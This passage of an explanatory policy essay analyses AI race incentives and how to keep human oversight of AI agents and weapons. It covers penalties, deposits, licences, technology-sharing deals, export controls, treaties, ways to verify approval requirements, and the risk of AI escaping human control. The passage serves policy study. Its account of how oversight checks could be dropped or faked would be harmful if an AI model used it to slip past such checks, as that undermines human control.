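If the prize is worth between 12.5 and 37.5, the players race even though the winner expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

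A penalty that falls only on the player that deploys doesn't cancel out. Tan shows that it must be at least 2*D*, or 200 in this example, to make a player as careful as someone who counted both players' losses. The penalty has to cover the player's own loss as well as its rival's, because the race leads the player to ignore both.

Tan accepts that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller penalty would still help. A penalty of 100 would raise the smallest prize worth the risk from 12.5 to 37.5. Since no court would be left to collect after global ruin, Tan proposes that developers deposit the penalty in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

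Such a deposit could be much smaller than 2*D*. In Tan's formula, the developer pays the penalty only when the AI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20% of the time in this example. A developer that deployed without a certificate would lose its deposit for certain, so a deposit of 40 would have the same effect as a penalty of 200.

Tan's players are equals, so the model doesn't show whether a laggard needs a larger penalty than a leader. It also assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI. If the rival would wait too, waiting would prevent the catastrophe, and the size of *D* would matter again. Even a large deposit may fail if losing the race means losing all power to a rival. Tan notes that a player in that position could rationally forfeit the deposit to win.

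### Cheaper ways to check an agent's work

Better tools can also reduce *h*, the time a person needs to check a result. If a check took 5 minutes instead of 20, the laggard in the earlier example would drop review only when the loss from an error was below 1.3, instead of 2.7. Leaders might be willing to share such tools, since one company's accident can bring regulation or public distrust on the whole industry.

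A tool that replaces the reviewer can make the trade more attractive, which is another example of risk compensation. Suppose the laggard loses 4 per error, so it keeps its reviewers and earns 1.6 an hour. It then gets an automatic monitor that catches half of its agent's errors. Now it can drop the reviewers and earn 2.4 an hour, but uncaught errors rise from zero to 0.6 an hour.

It would therefore be safer to give laggards tools that help a person check quickly, such as a clear summary of what an agent is about to change, than tools that let them do without the person. The exception is when reviewers are so tired or rushed that they catch less than the monitor would.

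Ukraine's fibre-optic drones are the best evidence that making oversight easier can discourage armies from handing control to software. Ukraine's military had strong reasons to let software take over, but it mostly kept pilots in control once cables made that possible. However, the cables also made the drones more accurate under jamming, so this doesn't show that an army would accept worse results to keep a human in charge.

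### Tests and licences

A government could require an agent to pass a test before it works unsupervised. The same minimum reliability would then apply to leaders and laggards. California's permits for driverless cars do something similar. But Uber could test its cars in Arizona instead, and software can cross borders even more easily.

Modest reliability takes few tests to verify. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a company would need about 300 successes in a row, and for 99.9% it would need about 3,000. Running that many tests is practical for booking train tickets but not for work that takes days, and no ordinary test would reveal a disaster that happens once in a million tasks. The company would also have to repeat the test after each major update, which would burden a small company that is behind more than a rich leader.

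Britain had no dedicated AI law in late 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants countries to agree on common safeguards before it introduces a law, but members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home.

Governments often delay rules because they fear losing a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the argument that a country should secure an unassailable lead first and regulate afterwards. It identifies three assumptions that must all be true:

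- A burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers down enough to affect the race.
- Being first adds more to a country's security than poorly governed AI takes away.

The first assumption looks doubtful. The United States has stayed ahead of China since at least 2023, but its lead is still only a matter of months. The second assumption is especially weak for rules about autonomy. Requiring a shopping agent to ask before it spends money would barely slow research on the next model. Such a rule could slow research if it also covered the agents that AI companies use to develop their own models. A government worried about the race could exempt those agents, but that would leave the most consequential use of AI unregulated.

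### Sharing what the winner gains

Competitors would have less reason to take risks if the gap between winning and losing were smaller. In Gan's model, most of the extra danger from racing came from competition for the prize. Under a proposed "windfall clause", developers would agree in advance that the winner will share the profits. In Tan's example, promising the loser 40% of the prize would make the players as careful as a penalty of 200 would. With an equal split, neither player would have any reason to go first.

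The winner's promise to pay would be hard to enforce. Tan assumes that the winner will dominate its rival militarily and economically, and a winner that powerful could break its promise.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes sharing technology during the race instead. Its model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power, much of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

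In their model, two states accumulate discoveries in AI, and one starts ahead. The race proceeds in rounds:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs money. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states.
2. Any discovery that takes a state past the frontier may turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later round, and the loser pays a cost.
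3. If the race goes on, the leader decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Ordinary discoveries also bring in income. The states split the income from what they both know, while the leader keeps all the income from what it alone knows.

Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The deal guarantees that the leader wins, and the laggard gets new technology without paying for research. Accidents are also less frequent, because only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has tested.

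Whether the states accept the deal depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works at only one distance:

| Laggard's distance behind | Would the laggard accept? | Would the leader keep its promise? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. When the laggard is far behind, the leader has too little to fear from a race to keep its promise to share discoveries. In this example, withholding one promised discovery would be worth about 8.6 to the leader over time. The leader would lose only about 6.4 by racing a laggard with no chance of winning, through the laggard's accidents and the leader's lost income as the laggard made its own discoveries. The leader would therefore cheat, and a laggard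 that expects this won't agree to stop its research.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it occurs when ordinary AI is valuable enough for a state to keep doing research even if it can't win. If ordinary AI is worth less, a distant laggard gives up on its own. If accidents would do enough damage, the leader will share technology even with a laggard that has no chance of winning, to stop it from experimenting. If ordinary AI is extremely valuable, no deal is possible, however large or small the gap. AI already has many paying customers, so a large country seems unlikely to abandon it merely because it couldn't be first.

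Cash payments don't work as well as sharing technology. If the leader pays in one lump sum, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard has fallen too far behind to threaten it, and the laggard knows this from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to the idea. Stafford and Trager point out that around 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. But many of the others had a powerful ally to protect them, and critics worry that civilian nuclear assistance helped spread the knowledge needed for weapons.

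Stafford and Trager's deal limits research, but a similar one could limit autonomy. A leader might offer its best models to a laggard that agreed to keep human approval for dangerous actions. Companies already buy access to their rivals' models, so a commercial version wouldn't be hard to arrange. But a more reliable model makes dropping approvals more tempting, and the leader would need some way to check that the laggard kept them.

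### Export controls and the size of the gap

Export controls on advanced chips are meant to widen the gap between a leader and its rivals. According to contest theory, a wider gap could make a laggard more or less reckless, depending on whether it still has a real chance of winning.

A laggard is more likely to give up if it is very unlikely to catch up, doesn't much fear the leader winning, and has little other use for the technology. It's more likely to gamble if it can still catch up and thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as a disaster. Roussel and colleagues include the loser's possible subjugation as a separate variable in their model for this reason. The same export controls could therefore lead a state to give up if it expects to live comfortably in second place, but to gamble if it expects to be dominated.

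Widening the gap can also rule out a technology-sharing deal, which would be a better solution. If a laggard is close enough for such a deal, pushing it further behind may remove the leader's reason to honor it.

A laggard that can't win might also try to stop the race by force. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers what would happen if superintelligence could destroy a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state that was about to lose such a race might attack its rival's data centres and chip factories, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. It would have less reason to attack if it thought it could win, but a close race also gives both sides the strongest reason to cut precautions.

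The evidence from China is limited. Ahmed names export controls as one cause of China's lag but doesn't show that they led Chinese companies to drop human approvals. A fair test would compare the approvals the companies' agents require before and after the controls reduced their access to chips.

Controls on the most advanced chips do little to limit autonomous weapons such as Russia's V2U drone, which don't need those chips. Tighter controls might make such weapons less accurate without making them less autonomous.

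### Agreements between rivals

Each rival may be willing to keep humans in control if it expects the others to do the same. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which states prefer mutual restraint to racing but will race if they expect others to.

Suppose each state gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 3 if it races alone, and 0 if it holds back alone. Each should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to. An agreement with good inspections could raise its confidence above that level. But if racing alone were worth 5, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better to race whatever its rival does, and more trust wouldn't help. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of losing control of superintelligence makes racing alone unattractive. A drone that picks its own targets is much less likely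 than superintelligence to destroy the country that launches it, so autonomous weapons look more like a prisoner's dilemma.

In November 2026 the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva but failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opponents including the United States and Russia blocked the mandate under a consensus rule. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

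The conference instead asked a group of government experts to draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed its 2024 plan. At the third summit, held in Spain in 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the new plan, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States, China, Russia and Israel declined.

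These four countries have very different positions in AI, so being behind doesn't explain why they refused. Some may also want autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Hiebert cites Georgetown University researchers who suggest that China's leaders are automating partly because they distrust their own officers, a motive that an agreement with the United States wouldn't remove.

Companies face a similar problem when a customer can play them off against each other. Hiebert reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and reached a deal with OpenAI to replace it on the same day. OpenAI is also a leading developer, so trailing companies such as xAI aren't the only ones ready to step in when a rival refuses. A limit that all suppliers shared would be harder for a customer to get around.

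Britain is seeking a broader agreement. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the proposal, which the government calls the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree to it in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency.

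Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. If they refuse, Britain may end up with neither an international agreement nor the domestic law it has put off. Governments could also promise to keep control of AI without knowing how to do so. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

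The wording will matter too. A pledge that humans will "retain control" could mean that a person approves every dangerous action, or only that someone can switch the system off, which a laggard could sign without changing anything.

### Verifying limits when software can change

Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy. Inspections have worked under those conditions. Limits on autonomy are much harder to verify. A drone that waits for permission and one that doesn't may be identical except for a software setting, which an army could change as soon as the inspectors left.

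Inspectors would do better to check things that a software update can't alter. Some V2U drones, for example, had no modem, so nobody could have been approving their targets in flight. An agreement could ban attack drones that lack a radio or cable link. This would outlaw the clearest cases, but a drone with a working radio might still attack without human approval.

Another approach is to control where the AI runs. OpenAI told critics of its Pentagon contract that the military could use its models only through the cloud. The company's national security chief said this keeps the models out of autonomous weapons because such weapons need to run AI on the device itself. Inspectors could check such a rule more easily than a promise about how a model will behave. But a drone with a good connection could take instructions from a model in a data centre, and one without can use a small open model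 instead.

States could also keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each strike, and let inspectors compare a sample with the number of operators on duty. If one person had supposedly approved hundreds of strikes in an hour, the approvals would be little evidence of human review. Armies would be reluctant to reveal these records during a war, when inspections would be most useful.

Consumer agents are far easier to check. A regulator could buy the product, give it a few hundred errands, and count how often it asked for permission. The regulator could repeat the test without warning after each update.

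Tan argues that good verification can make a race safer early on, because a leader that sees its rival isn't close can slow down. Near the end, however, a laggard that sees the leader about to succeed may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize, so that the laggard has less to fear from losing.

### Pausing from behind

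A laggard could also pause first, without an agreement. If it is going to lose anyway, it might prefer to lose to a leader that has time to be careful. If the laggard paused and proved that it had, it would remove the leader's main reason to hurry.

Stopping makes sense for the laggard only if it has very little chance of winning, would gain little from building its own system after the leader, and would rather see the leader win than have AI escape human control. The leader must also respond by slowing down. To do that, it must believe that a pause would make its AI safer, be able to verify that the laggard has stopped, and be confident that it could resume in time if the laggard started again.

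The payoffs from the race models show how small the laggard's chance of winning must be. A disaster costs it 1 and the leader's victory costs it *e*, its enmity. Suppose the risk of disaster is *r*₁ if both race and *r*₀ if both pause, after which the leader wins. The laggard should pause if its chance of winning a race that doesn't end in disaster is below

(*r*₁ − *r*₀)(1 − *e*) / [(1 − *r*₁)*e*]

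If a pause would cut the risk of disaster from 15% to 5%, a laggard with an enmity of 0.5 should pause when its chance of winning is below about 12%. At an enmity of 0.9, that threshold falls to 1.3%. A laggard that considers defeat as bad as disaster should never pause, because it gains nothing from a safer victory for its rival.

The conditions are hard to meet together. A laggard can make itself more certain of losing by weakening its own program, but few governments would choose to. If progress comes in sudden jumps, neither side can be sure who would win, and the leader can't be sure that a pause is safe. A pause of a few months may also be too short to reduce the risk much.

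The argument is weaker still for everyday agents. A company in second place can earn a great deal, so it has no reason to leave the market for the sake of a safer winner. If a trailing company keeps requiring human approval, the more likely reason is that its customers want it, as Microsoft's customers may.

### Which measures suit which cases

The most promising measure depends on why the laggard might loosen control and whether anyone can punish it:

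| Case | More promising | Less promising |
|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | Liability, and premiums that rise with errors | Technology-sharing deals |
| Startup with few assets | Compulsory insurance, deposits or licences | Liability alone |
| Self-driving car company | Permits that depend on test results | Voluntary promises |
| Army under heavy jamming | Links that resist jamming, and limits on hardware | Liability and chip controls |
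| State racing for a decisive technology | Technology sharing at the right gap, and verified restraint | Controls that leave it behind but within reach |
| Nuclear state that fears a first strike | Command systems that could survive an attack | Penalties, and promises to share benefits later |

Firms are easier to influence than states because a government can fine them, require insurance, or withdraw their permits. It can do this without knowing whether a company dropped human review because it was behind, short of money, or run by a founder who likes risk. The motive matters more with states. A state that wants prestige or profit might accept a share of the benefits, while one that distrusts its own officers might automate even if it had no foreign rival.

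Most of these measures fail when the laggard fears destruction. A fine is trivial compared with losing a war, a state that expects its rival to destroy it won't trust that rival to share the benefits later, and export controls that widen the gap give it more to fear. The remaining option is to reduce that fear. Katzke and Futerman cite a 1990 statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union sought to remove the "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by favouring weapons that could survive one. A state whose command is likely to survive an attack has much less reason to accept the risk of an accident, as in the earlier example of pre-delegation. A laggard may be too poor to protect its command alone. The leader could help by giving up weapons designed to destroy that command, although it may value those weapons most.
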